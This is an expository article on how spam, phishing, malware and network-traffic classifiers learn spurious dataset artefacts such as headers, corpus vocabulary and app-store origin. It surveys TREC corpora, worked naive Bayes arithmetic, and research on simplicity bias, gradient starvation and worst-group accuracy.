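The table below gives the scores of four filters. Each score is the probability, in percent, that the filter ranks a randomly chosen ham message as more spam-like than a randomly chosen spam message, so lower is better.

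| Filter | Public (disguised spam) | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-compression filter (best overall) | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.285 | 0.135 |
| dbacl | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.835 | 0.411 |
| Bogofilter | 0.048 | 0.045 | 1.426 | 0.792 |
| SpamBayes | 0.164 | 0.138 | 1.892 | 0.294 |

For every filter here, scores vary by a factor of four or more across the private collections, so a public collection would have to be very unusual to stand out. The public collection is still at the easy end, since fourteen of the twenty filters with the best overall scores did better on it than on any private collection. We would expect this if those filters had detected traces of the forgery.

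This is not proof, because several of the twenty filters are variants of the same program and the collections differ in other ways too. For example, S. B.'s mail includes only 775 spam messages, so a filter that learns as it goes has few examples of spam to learn from. But overall scores could not have settled the question either way. If Enron's mail was harder to classify than ordinary private mail, filters could have relied heavily on the forgery and still had ordinary scores.

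Testing filters on particular messages would give better evidence. The collection includes roughly 2,000 unaltered spam messages that Enron employees received. If filters relied on the disguise applied to the added spam, they should miss more of these messages than of the added spam, although the difference in age would complicate the comparison. A cleaner test would be to disguise ham from another company in the same way and see whether the filters rejected more of it than of Enron's own ham.

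Another check is to inspect what the filters have learned. Cormack and Lynam did this before the competition, but with two filters that work mainly with words and rules. The best filter in the competition, a compression filter, modelled text character by character, so it could pick up traces that a list of words does not show, much as the line endings affected Peters's character-based version. Its error was between three and four times lower on the public collection than on Mr. X's mail, while Bogofilter, which had been used to search for artefacts, did about equally well on both. This fits the suspicion that some traces survived below the level of words, but dbacl shows a similar gap, and two or three filters are too few to establish a pattern.

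In a 2008 review, Cormack illustrated how a character-based filter learns by running one on the To: lines of 18 messages. It came to treat "ENRON" in capitals, quotation marks and certain employees' names as signs of ham, and "enron" in lower case as a sign of spam. The company's internal mail system may have written addresses differently from outside senders, so these differences need not be a result of forgery. Either way, a filter that relied on them would have learned details of Enron's mail system that would be useless for filtering mail elsewhere.

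Cormack and Lynam made a more cautious claim than the later article did. They expected further analysis to uncover artefacts in the public collection that had helped or hindered the filters. The evidence supports their claim that the disguise was good enough to prevent obviously absurd results.

### A second disguise and an undisguised comparison

The 2006 competition provides better evidence that disguising spam helps, partly because the spam in one of its collections was not disguised. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes an English collection made of ham and some spam from the web, plus about 22,000 newer spam messages. This time the organisers matched each added message to a particular ham message and altered the spam to show the same recipient, mail server and period. The Chinese collection, which was not disguised, was closer to the one Peters had started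 with. Its ham came from a mailing list, and its spam came from a spam trap (an address that exists only to attract spam) in the same internet domain.

Two of the best filters, OSBF-Lua and a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) from Tufts University, scored as follows on the same measure as before:

| Collection | Source of ham and spam | OSBF-Lua | Tufts perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, public | Mailing list and spam trap | 0.0035 | 0.0031 |
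| English, public | Web, plus disguised spam | 0.0540 | 0.0602 |
| Mr. X, private | One person's mail | 0.0363 | 0.0691 |
| S. B., private | One person's mail | 0.1300 | 0.3379 |

The error rates for the disguised English collection are close to those for Mr. X's mail, but those for the Chinese collection are at least ten times lower. Cormack remarks that the Chinese collection was much easier than the others but does not explain why. The separate sources are the most obvious possible cause, but the messages are also in another language, and a single list covers a narrower range of subjects than a person's mail.

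### One server, three months

*TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes a collection of 75,419 messages, 25,220 of them ham, which includes everything delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. The organisers did not need to disguise the headers, because ham and spam came from the same server and period, so neither the server's own header lines nor the year can separate the classes.

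Using all of a person's mail also avoids the bias of selecting messages. Cormack recounts an early experiment by Sahami and colleagues that used a selection of messages from a user's inbox. Their filter rejected no ham and missed 1.7% of spam. When they trained it on everything one person received and tested it on the following week's mail, it rejected 1.7% of ham and missed 20% of spam. The samples were small, but the difference in missed spam is large.

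The collection still had artefacts despite the shared server. According to *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), some of its accounts were honeypots, addresses that the organisers published on the web to attract spam. A honeypot has no real correspondents, so a filter can learn to label its mail as spam from the address in the To: line alone.

### Filters trained on one collection and tested on another

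Testing a filter on a different collection directly shows how far it depends on the one it was trained on. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested filters across five public collections: Ling-Spam (2000), SpamAssassin (2002–2006), Enron-Spam (2006), the TREC 2007 collection and CSDMC (2010). They trained four filters on each collection, combining naive Bayes or a support vector machine with one of two ways of counting words. All the filters were over 95% accurate on mail from their own collection, but nearly all did worse on other collections, often by a large margin.

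The review emphasises a worst error rate of 48.81%. According to its table, this came from a filter trained on the 2010 mail and tested on Ling-Spam, but its text says the filter was trained on Ling-Spam. Another filter trained on the 2010 mail did worse, misclassifying 67% of Ling-Spam and marking 79% of its ham as spam. Only about a sixth of Ling-Spam is spam, so labelling every message as ham would be right 83% of the time.

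Jáñez-Martino and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in spam over time and to differences between sources. Their results suggest that the sources mattered more. These are the scores of the support vector machine with TF-IDF, a scheme that gives rare words more weight:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Ham rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDMC (2010) | SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 98.6% | 0.9% |
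| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | CSDMC (2010) | 92.2% | 0.9% |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | TREC 2007 | 78.1% | 47.6% |
| TREC 2007 | Enron-Spam (2006) | 56.9% | 73.3% |

SpamAssassin and CSDMC are at least four years apart, but both consist largely of messages from public forums, and filters transfer well between them. The other two collections are only about a year apart, but filters transfer badly between them. One has ham from a few Enron employees, and the other has mail from an unrelated server. The ordering is the same for Naive Bayes, but the gaps are smaller. Some of the agreement between SpamAssassin and CSDMC could come from shared messages, because SpamAssassin mail was removed from Enron-Spam but CSDMC was used unchanged.

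Headers cannot explain all of the drop in accuracy between collections. Ling-Spam has no headers apart from the Subject line, yet a naive Bayes filter trained on it fell from 99% accuracy to between 75% and 82% on the other collections. The share of spam also varies from 17% to 67% across the five collections, which would lower accuracy even if every word kept its meaning.

The researchers also tested the filters on Guenter's spam from 2010 and 2018. Filters trained on Ling-Spam caught between 52% and 80% of the 2018 messages, and those trained on Enron-Spam caught between 81% and 91%. The review suggests that the Enron-Spam filters did well because their training data includes some of Guenter's earlier spam. That may be right, but the test contains no ham, so it cannot distinguish a filter that recognises spam from one that labels everything as spam. A support vector machine trained on the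 TREC 2007 mail caught the most 2018 spam, 97%, but it also rejected 73% of Enron's ham.

### Enron's vocabulary in a phishing detector

Researchers still use Enron's mail as a source of legitimate messages. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) combined three public datasets into a collection of 53,973 emails, some from Enron. They trained a classifier to recognise phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), using only the text of each message and deleting web addresses, email addresses and digits. Their best model, a logistic regression, was 95.41% accurate on held-out messages.

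Logistic regression multiplies each word's weight in a message by that word's coefficient and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of phishing. The two strongest signs of a legitimate message were "enron", with a coefficient of −5.42, and "vince", evidently an employee's name, with −4.87. If "enron" has a weight of 0.2 in a message, it contributes −1.08, which divides the odds of phishing by about three. "Houston", the city where Enron had its headquarters, had a coefficient of −3.41, compared with −3.12 for "meeting".

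For a filter running at Enron, the company's name might have been valid evidence that an email was legitimate, like "python" on a list for Python programmers. In a detector for the general public, it is an artefact of where the researchers got their legitimate mail. The disguise that TREC used in 2005 put employees' names into the spam as well, so it would have made those names less useful for identifying legitimate mail. It would have had less effect on "houston", which appears in the legitimate mail because of what Enron's staff wrote about.

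Chakravorty and colleagues noticed the problem and recommended that future systems filter out such vocabulary. They did not comment on "http", the strongest sign of phishing, with a coefficient of 7.12. The word should have been rare, because they had deleted web addresses before training. It may have remained because some of the source data contained addresses broken up by spaces, which the deletion rule would not recognise. If so, its coefficient would partly reflect the formatting of one dataset.

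The researchers deployed the model as a public web service and wrote three emails to check how well it would generalise. The model correctly classified a crude phishing message and a note about a project meeting, but it classified an advertisement for a weekend sale as phishing with 90% confidence. None of the emails mentions Enron, Vince or Houston, so the check could not show how the model handles a phishing email containing one of those words.

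## Why training favours these features and why they then fail

The phishing detector that treated "enron" as a sign of honest mail was trained correctly. *Ordinary training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data, and in those data the word was excellent evidence. We can work out exactly how many errors such a choice leads to by using an invented spam filter with only two clues.

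### A filter with two clues

Suppose that ham and spam are equally common, and that a filter uses two clues that are independent of each other within each class. The first clue is in the body of the message, perhaps whether it offers something for sale, and it indicates the correct class for 85% of ham and 85% of spam wherever the filter runs. The second is a header line that a mailing list adds. In the training mail, 98% of ham and 1% of spam carry this line. At the company that later installs the filter, few people subscribe to the list, and 5% of ham and 5% of spam carry the line.

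Suppose that the filter uses naive Bayes, like the newsgroup demonstration. With classes of equal size, the weights of the clues add up to the natural logarithm of the odds of spam, so a positive total means spam. The weights are:

- body cue: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, added if the cue points to spam and subtracted if it points to ham
- header line present: ln(0.01 / 0.98) = −4.58
- header line absent: ln(0.99 / 0.02) = +3.90

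Both header weights are more than twice the size of the body weight. The header therefore always decides, and the body cue only makes the filter more or less confident:

| Header line | Body cue points to | Log-odds of spam | Estimated chance of spam | Actual share of spam at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Ham | −6.3 | 0.2% | 15% |
| Present | Spam | −2.9 | 5.5% | 85% |
| Absent | Ham | +2.2 | 89.7% | 15% |
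| Absent | Spam | +5.6 | 99.6% | 85% |

On mail like its training mail, the filter classifies 98% of ham and 99% of spam correctly, so its accuracy is 98.5%. At the company it still catches 95% of spam but also sends 95% of ham to the spam folder, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A filter that used only the body cue would be 85% accurate in both places.

The header rule can be a bad choice even when the header is still linked to the label. If a share h of ham and a share s of spam carry the line, the rule's accuracy is (h + 1 − s) / 2. This exceeds the 85% accuracy of a filter that ignores headers only if h is more than 70 percentage points above s. If 1% of spam carries the line, more than 71% of ham has to carry it. A fall in the share of ham with the line from 98% to 70% is therefore enough to make the header rule less accurate than the filter that ignores headers.

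### The header is the best choice for the training data

Because the two clues are independent within each class, naive Bayes gives the exact probabilities for the training distribution. No other rule based on these clues can beat 98.5% accuracy there. More mail from the same source would only make the estimates of the 98% and the 1% more precise. On a held-out test of 10,000 messages, the filter would score 98.5%, give or take about 0.1 points, and the filter that uses only the body cue would score 13.5 points lower.

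Training mail from elsewhere can help, but only if there is enough of it. If a tenth of the training mail came from companies like the one in the example, the weights would shift, but the header would still determine every classification. When the share reaches about 17%, the weight for an absent header drops below 1.73, and the body cue starts to determine how messages without the header are classified. Accuracy at the company then jumps from 50% to 83%, while accuracy on the original mail falls from 98.5% to 92%.

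Such spurious correlations therefore help a classifier as long as the data stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression models between low dependence on the spurious feature and low error on data from the training distribution.

More data of the same kind can even make the problem worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained neural networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. Each image also carried a watermark, a pixel pattern from a set specific to the image's environment. The watermarks allowed better predictions, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which are useless in a new environment.

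### Simplicity bias

In the invented example, the header adds information because the body cue is wrong 15% of the time, but a classifier can rely on an unreliable feature even when a reliable one is sufficient. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that an animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel. Yet a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand does badly when the backgrounds are swapped. Something about the training itself must favour the background.

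A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Gradient descent starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them in small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of error that also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples. Many sets of weights may fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with.

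*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of this procedure to find simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

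They then built artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own, but one feature needed only a single cut to separate the classes, while the others needed several. They tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling a feature's values among the examples. The network did no better than guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the others together did not affect its accuracy, even when there were 249 of them.

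The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could be right only 95% of the time, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% once the simple feature was removed. The networks were therefore not simply using the best predictor. Here the bias lowers accuracy even on held-out data, whereas the header in the invented example raises it.

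All of these datasets were artificial, and the idea that misleading features in real data are usually the simple ones was only a hypothesis. A header line is simple in that a single threshold separates messages that have it from those that don't, but so is the word "sale". In a filter that counts single words, every feature is about equally simple, so simplicity bias cannot explain why such a filter prefers "Posting" to "God". Simplicity bias matters more for networks that could in principle combine many words to detect what the sender is asking for.

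### Later work on simplicity bias

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier evidence for simplicity bias came from semi-synthetic data, where it is easy to say what a feature is. They defined the bias rigorously and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the whole course of training in a network of this kind. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is informative alone. The third value agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. They prove that the network learns the third value first, and exponentially fast. It ends up right on almost every example where that value agrees with the label and wrong on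 almost every example where it doesn't, even when there is enough data for it to have learned the true rule without the third value present.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated training with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut, with some units computing the rule and others the shortcut. How much a network relies on a misleading feature therefore depends heavily on how many counterexamples are in its training data, much as the invented filter changed its behaviour at 17%.

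The training algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. The training images were handwritten digits with an added pixel that indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD did better. When the pixel was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel and Muon did better. This revises earlier claims that SGD's simplicity bias is harmful whenever there are spurious features.

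Marty and colleagues offer a way to predict which feature wins. They treat learning as compression, in which the best model minimises

total length = length of the model + N × average bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples. A simple model is short but may spend more bits on each label. As N grows, the second term dominates, so a network should drop a simple shortcut once it has enough data to pay for a more complex and more accurate rule. In their experiments with digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted ones.

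More data can therefore end a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if the stable feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does. In the invented spam filter, the header is the better predictor. Encoding the labels takes 0.11 bits per message with the header alone and 0.61 with the body cue alone, so the header's advantage grows with every message. The theory is also incomplete, because Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a model from how quickly a network learns the feature in isolation but do not explain why networks learn some features faster than others.

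### Gradient starvation

One proposed mechanism is that learning one feature removes the training signal for learning others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues called this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a general theory of it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

It follows from the shape of the usual loss, cross-entropy. Let m be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label of an example. The influence of that example on the next step of training is proportional to

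1 / (1 + e^m).

At the start of training, m is about 0 and each message's influence on the weights is 0.5. Once a network has learned the header rule from the invented mail, m is 4.58 for a ham message with the header line, and the message's influence has fallen to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. This happens even if its body has much in common with other ham. Most of the remaining influence comes from the few messages that break the header rule.

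Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting did not change the result.

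Their theorem covers two coupled features, meaning features that occur in the same examples. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, any further increase in its strength reduces the network's final response to feature 2. The proof assumes two classes and extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same kind of suppression without the linear approximation. Learning of the true rule slowed exponentially as the shortcut grew.

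The experiments on images are harder to interpret. In one, Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images, then reversed the relation in the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, as the header is in the spam example, and a network would have relied on it even without starvation.

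Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is better evidence, because hair colour is visible in the picture. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of test images overall but on only 40.4% of blond men. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which the theory predicts will stop strong features from starving weak ones, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%. The network could evidently have learned more about hair than it did. But this version of the penalty had four settings to tune, so the result does not show that the theory alone predicted the gain.

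*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses starvation to explain a similar pattern in images where texture matters most. The networks relied on either a few coarse patterns or many fine ones, and often on the coarse ones even though the fine ones predicted the label better. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers cannot rely on the shortcut alone because they have to model the whole input. However, naive Bayes is a generative classifier, and the header still determines its prediction in the invented example.

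Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful when the strong feature is reliable, because a network that ignores weaker features has less opportunity to overfit.

### Two skews in the data

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a classifier would still use a misleading feature if the task were as easy as possible. In their tasks, a linear boundary on the stable features predicts the label perfectly, and the misleading feature takes only two values and is independent of the stable ones within each class. The failure therefore can't be explained by the stable features carrying too little information or needing a more complex boundary. The researchers identified two other causes and proved that linear classifiers do not use the misleading feature in these tasks when both are absent.

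The *geometric skew* arises because gradient descent tends towards small weights. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, long training leads to the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side by a fixed margin. On images of digits, fitting more examples with the stable features takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual examples, but they assume the pattern and do not prove it. Given this pattern, a classifier can keep its weights smaller by also using the misleading feature. A modest weight on that feature fits the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label, and the stable features then need only enough weight to fit the minority.

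Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything, both using only stable features. If the misleading feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so flipping the misleading feature lowers an example's score from 1 to −0.2 or lower, and the classifier gets it wrong. With r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, and the same example keeps a score of at least 0.78. The value of r falls as counterexamples become rarer.

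The *statistical skew* arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the spurious feature is as large as the stable feature and agrees with the label in a share p of examples. The first step of gradient descent then moves the spurious feature's weight 2p − 1 times as far as the stable feature's weight. For the header, which is right 98.5% of the time, this ratio is 0.97. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a matching condition in a simple linear model, which follows the spurious feature when that feature's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the stable feature's strength.

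Later steps correct the mistake slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the misleading feature relative to the stable one declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the relative influence at step 1,000 does not halve until step 1,000,000.

One experiment isolated the statistical skew in neural networks. It started with two copies of every image, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it did not. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundaries fit the data, so this introduced no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the added feature. Mail collections may well have the same problem, since a spam campaign can consist of thousands of nearly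 identical messages.

The proofs apply only to linear classifiers on these very easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes of failure in realistic tasks. They conclude that no single mechanism explains why classifiers rely on misleading features, so a single remedy is unlikely to be enough.

### Model size

Average accuracy can hide this. We can divide the invented training mail into four groups, by label and by whether the header line is present. The filter correctly classifies every ham message with the line and every spam message without it, and misclassifies all the others. Its average accuracy is 98.5%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, is 0%.

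Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models can do worse on this measure while improving on average. They used the hair-colour task and a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water. To protect the small groups, they gave the errors of each group equal total weight in training:

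| Task | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Memorisation is one explanation for the difference between large and small models. A model with enough weights can fit every training example, including those that contradict its general rule. In the invented mail, a large model could use the header and memorise the 1.5% of messages that break the header rule, or use the body cue and memorise the 15% that break that one. Memorising takes larger weights, and training favours small ones, so the model uses the header, which leaves it fewer messages to memorise. Counting the exceptions more heavily during training does not help, because the model has memorised them anyway. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. If it relied on the header, it would get half of the reweighted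 examples wrong, so it has to use the body.

Simulations supported this account. Large models did worse only when the majority groups were large enough and the misleading feature was informative enough. When all the groups were the same size, large models did better than small ones.

The finding applies only to training with reweighted groups, which requires knowing the misleading feature in advance, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size.

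Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined ordinary training more closely, with several kinds of network for images and text. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. *Pretrained* networks, which had already learned from another large dataset, often improved with size, but networks that started from random weights did not. On the waterbirds, replacing a pretrained network of 18 layers with one of 152 cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, this may be because pretraining has already taught the network much of what it needs to recognise a bird, which makes the stable feature easier to learn from the new data.

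Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. One common method, showing the network examples of the rarer class more often, made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on, both on the hair-colour task and on a collection of online comments. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks saw the few examples in the smallest group so often that they overfitted them.

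## Similar failures in network, malware and code classifiers

Security researchers often build datasets as spam researchers did, taking attacks from one source and harmless examples from another. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten methodological mistakes. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers, and data that at least partly failed to represent the problem in 90%. The 20% figure is probably too low, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often could not tell whether a model relied on artefacts if its developers had not tried to explain its decisions.

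Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models in security, published in 2023 and 2024. They judged spurious correlations to be present in four papers, partly present in one and likely present in another 17 (23.6%). "Likely" meant that the reviewers had strong grounds for suspicion but no explicit evidence. Only two papers discussed the problem. The two reviews share three authors but use different categories, so their figures cannot show whether the problem is becoming more common.

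### Malware from a different app store

Researchers can easily create an artefact by accident when they sample from AndroZoo, a collection of over 11 million Android apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. A random sample of harmless and malicious apps will therefore contain two classes that differ in origin.

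Arp and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the second added 1,000 from Google Play. On each dataset they trained linear support vector machines with the features of two existing detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS:

| Features | Source of malware | Accuracy | Malware detected |
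|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 94.8% | 73.4% |

With DREBIN's features, the share of malware missed rises from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy hardly changes because harmless apps outnumber malicious ones by ten to one, so labelling every app harmless would give 91% accuracy. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, which reflects where an app came from more than what it does.

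The experiment does not show that the artefact caused the whole difference. Each classifier was tested on the same kind of data it had learned from, and malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to recognise. Testing the first classifier on the second dataset would have shown more directly how much malware it misses when an app's store no longer indicates whether the app is malware.

### What packet headers record

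Internet traffic travels in packets, each with a header of control fields followed by a payload, the data being sent. Network operators want to know which application or website produced a stream of traffic, or whether malware did, but encryption now hides most payloads from them. Many researchers therefore train neural networks on the raw bytes of packets, including the headers.

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, identify header fields that can reveal how the traffic was recorded:

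| Field | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | The machines at each end and their connection numbers | Which devices and servers the researchers used |
| IP identification, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | Counters that usually start at a random value | Which session the packet belongs to |
| Timestamps | Readings of the sender's and receiver's clocks | When the session took place |
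| Window size | How much data the sender is ready to receive | Congestion and free memory at the time |
| Time to live | How many more routers the packet may pass through | The route through the network |

Another problem is the server name, which many encrypted connections still send unencrypted as they open. Researchers often use this name to label the traffic, so a model given the name as input can get the label directly from it.

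The counters can inflate test results when researchers split the packets of one session between the training and test sets. A sequence number can take about 4.3 billion values. It starts at random and goes up by one for each byte sent, so a session that transfers a million bytes covers only 0.02% of the range. The leading digits barely change, so a classifier can recognise a test packet because it resembles training packets from the same session. This does not help with a new session, which starts from a new random number unrelated to the application.

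Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested two leading models, ET-BERT and YaTC, by hiding parts of the traffic and retraining the models each time. They used two datasets with modern encryption and ten classes from each, so guessing would score about 0.10. The figures below are averages for the six ways of dividing up traffic that allow packets from one session into both the training and test sets:

| What the models could use | ET-BERT | YaTC |
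|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Everything, with addresses and ports randomised | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Headers only, with addresses and ports randomised | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Everything, with all the suspect fields they identified randomised | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Encrypted payload only | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Once the addresses and ports were gone, ET-BERT scored 0.63 with or without the payload, so it evidently learned nothing useful from the encrypted content. Encryption should ensure this, since it makes everything about the content except its length look random. YaTC did use the payload, but its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.39 when the researchers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, so it was probably using the payload's length.

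Wickramasinghe and colleagues suggest that some models succeeded because much of their data was unencrypted, rather than because they found patterns in encrypted data, as some earlier researchers had claimed. In ISCXVPN2016, a popular dataset of virtual private network (VPN) traffic, 98.9% of sessions were unencrypted.

The score of 0.49 suggests that headers also contain some genuine evidence, such as packet lengths. But the researchers did not randomise the time-to-live field, so part of that score could still come from the route the packets took.

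### Relying on a field without needing it

In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) used the same VPN dataset to train a set of decision trees on only the source port, destination port and sequence number of each packet. The trees identified the application with 93.3% accuracy. A neural network that read the first 600 bytes of each packet, with the addresses hidden, scored 93.6%.

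Hiding the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers from the trained network cut its accuracy to 50.2%. When retrained without those fields, it scored 91.1%. The network had relied heavily on them, although it could do almost as well without them. In the newsgroup demonstration, by contrast, retraining on stripped posts recovered none of the lost accuracy.

The 91.1% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on other networks. The retrained model's input still included timestamps and window sizes, and most sessions in the dataset have readable payloads. Removing the most obvious shortcut may only have led the model to rely on another.

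### Ranking fields by mutual information

Wickramasinghe and colleagues chose the suspect fields from the technical standards that define them. Wang and colleagues instead searched 19 public datasets for fields that are unusually informative about the label. Their measure starts from *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing a field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

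The sum runs over all combinations of field value and label. A field with a different value in every packet would get the highest possible score, even if the values were random, because each value occurs with only one label. The researchers therefore use *adjusted* mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E)

Here E is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is entropy, which measures a variable's uncertainty. A score near 0 means the field is no more informative about the label than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means the field and label determine each other.

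Addresses and ports ranked near the top of the features for all three tasks studied: classifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. For malware, the window size and the receiving device's hardware address also ranked highly.

The ranking reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, but a person still has to decide which of those fields are artefacts, because good features also score highly. The ranking can also miss artefacts. Wang and colleagues argue that any shortcut must share information with the label, but a single field may share none on its own, as the XOR task that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied shows.

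Wang and colleagues had better evidence than a high score that the window size depends on the network. They compared recordings of the same applications on a stable 100-megabit network and on a poor 10-megabit one with delays and lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution differed between the two networks with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size, but only 0.05 for the length of the IP packet and 0.53 for the TCP flags, which mark events such as the opening of a connection. A classifier that learned typical window sizes on the first network would have learned a good deal about that network.

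Removing suspect fields had less effect on a neural network called NetMamba than on ET-BERT. Randomising addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy by between 1 and 14 percentage points on six datasets. Randomising the time to live or the window size lowered it by at most six points, and on some datasets accuracy rose slightly. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues kept each session entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, which makes the session counters much less useful. They also changed one group of fields at a time, so the model could still use the others.

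### When a header is legitimate evidence

A spam filter can ignore the headers and still use the message text, but a classifier of encrypted traffic has little besides headers, packet lengths and timing. Discarding all the headers is therefore impractical for traffic classifiers.

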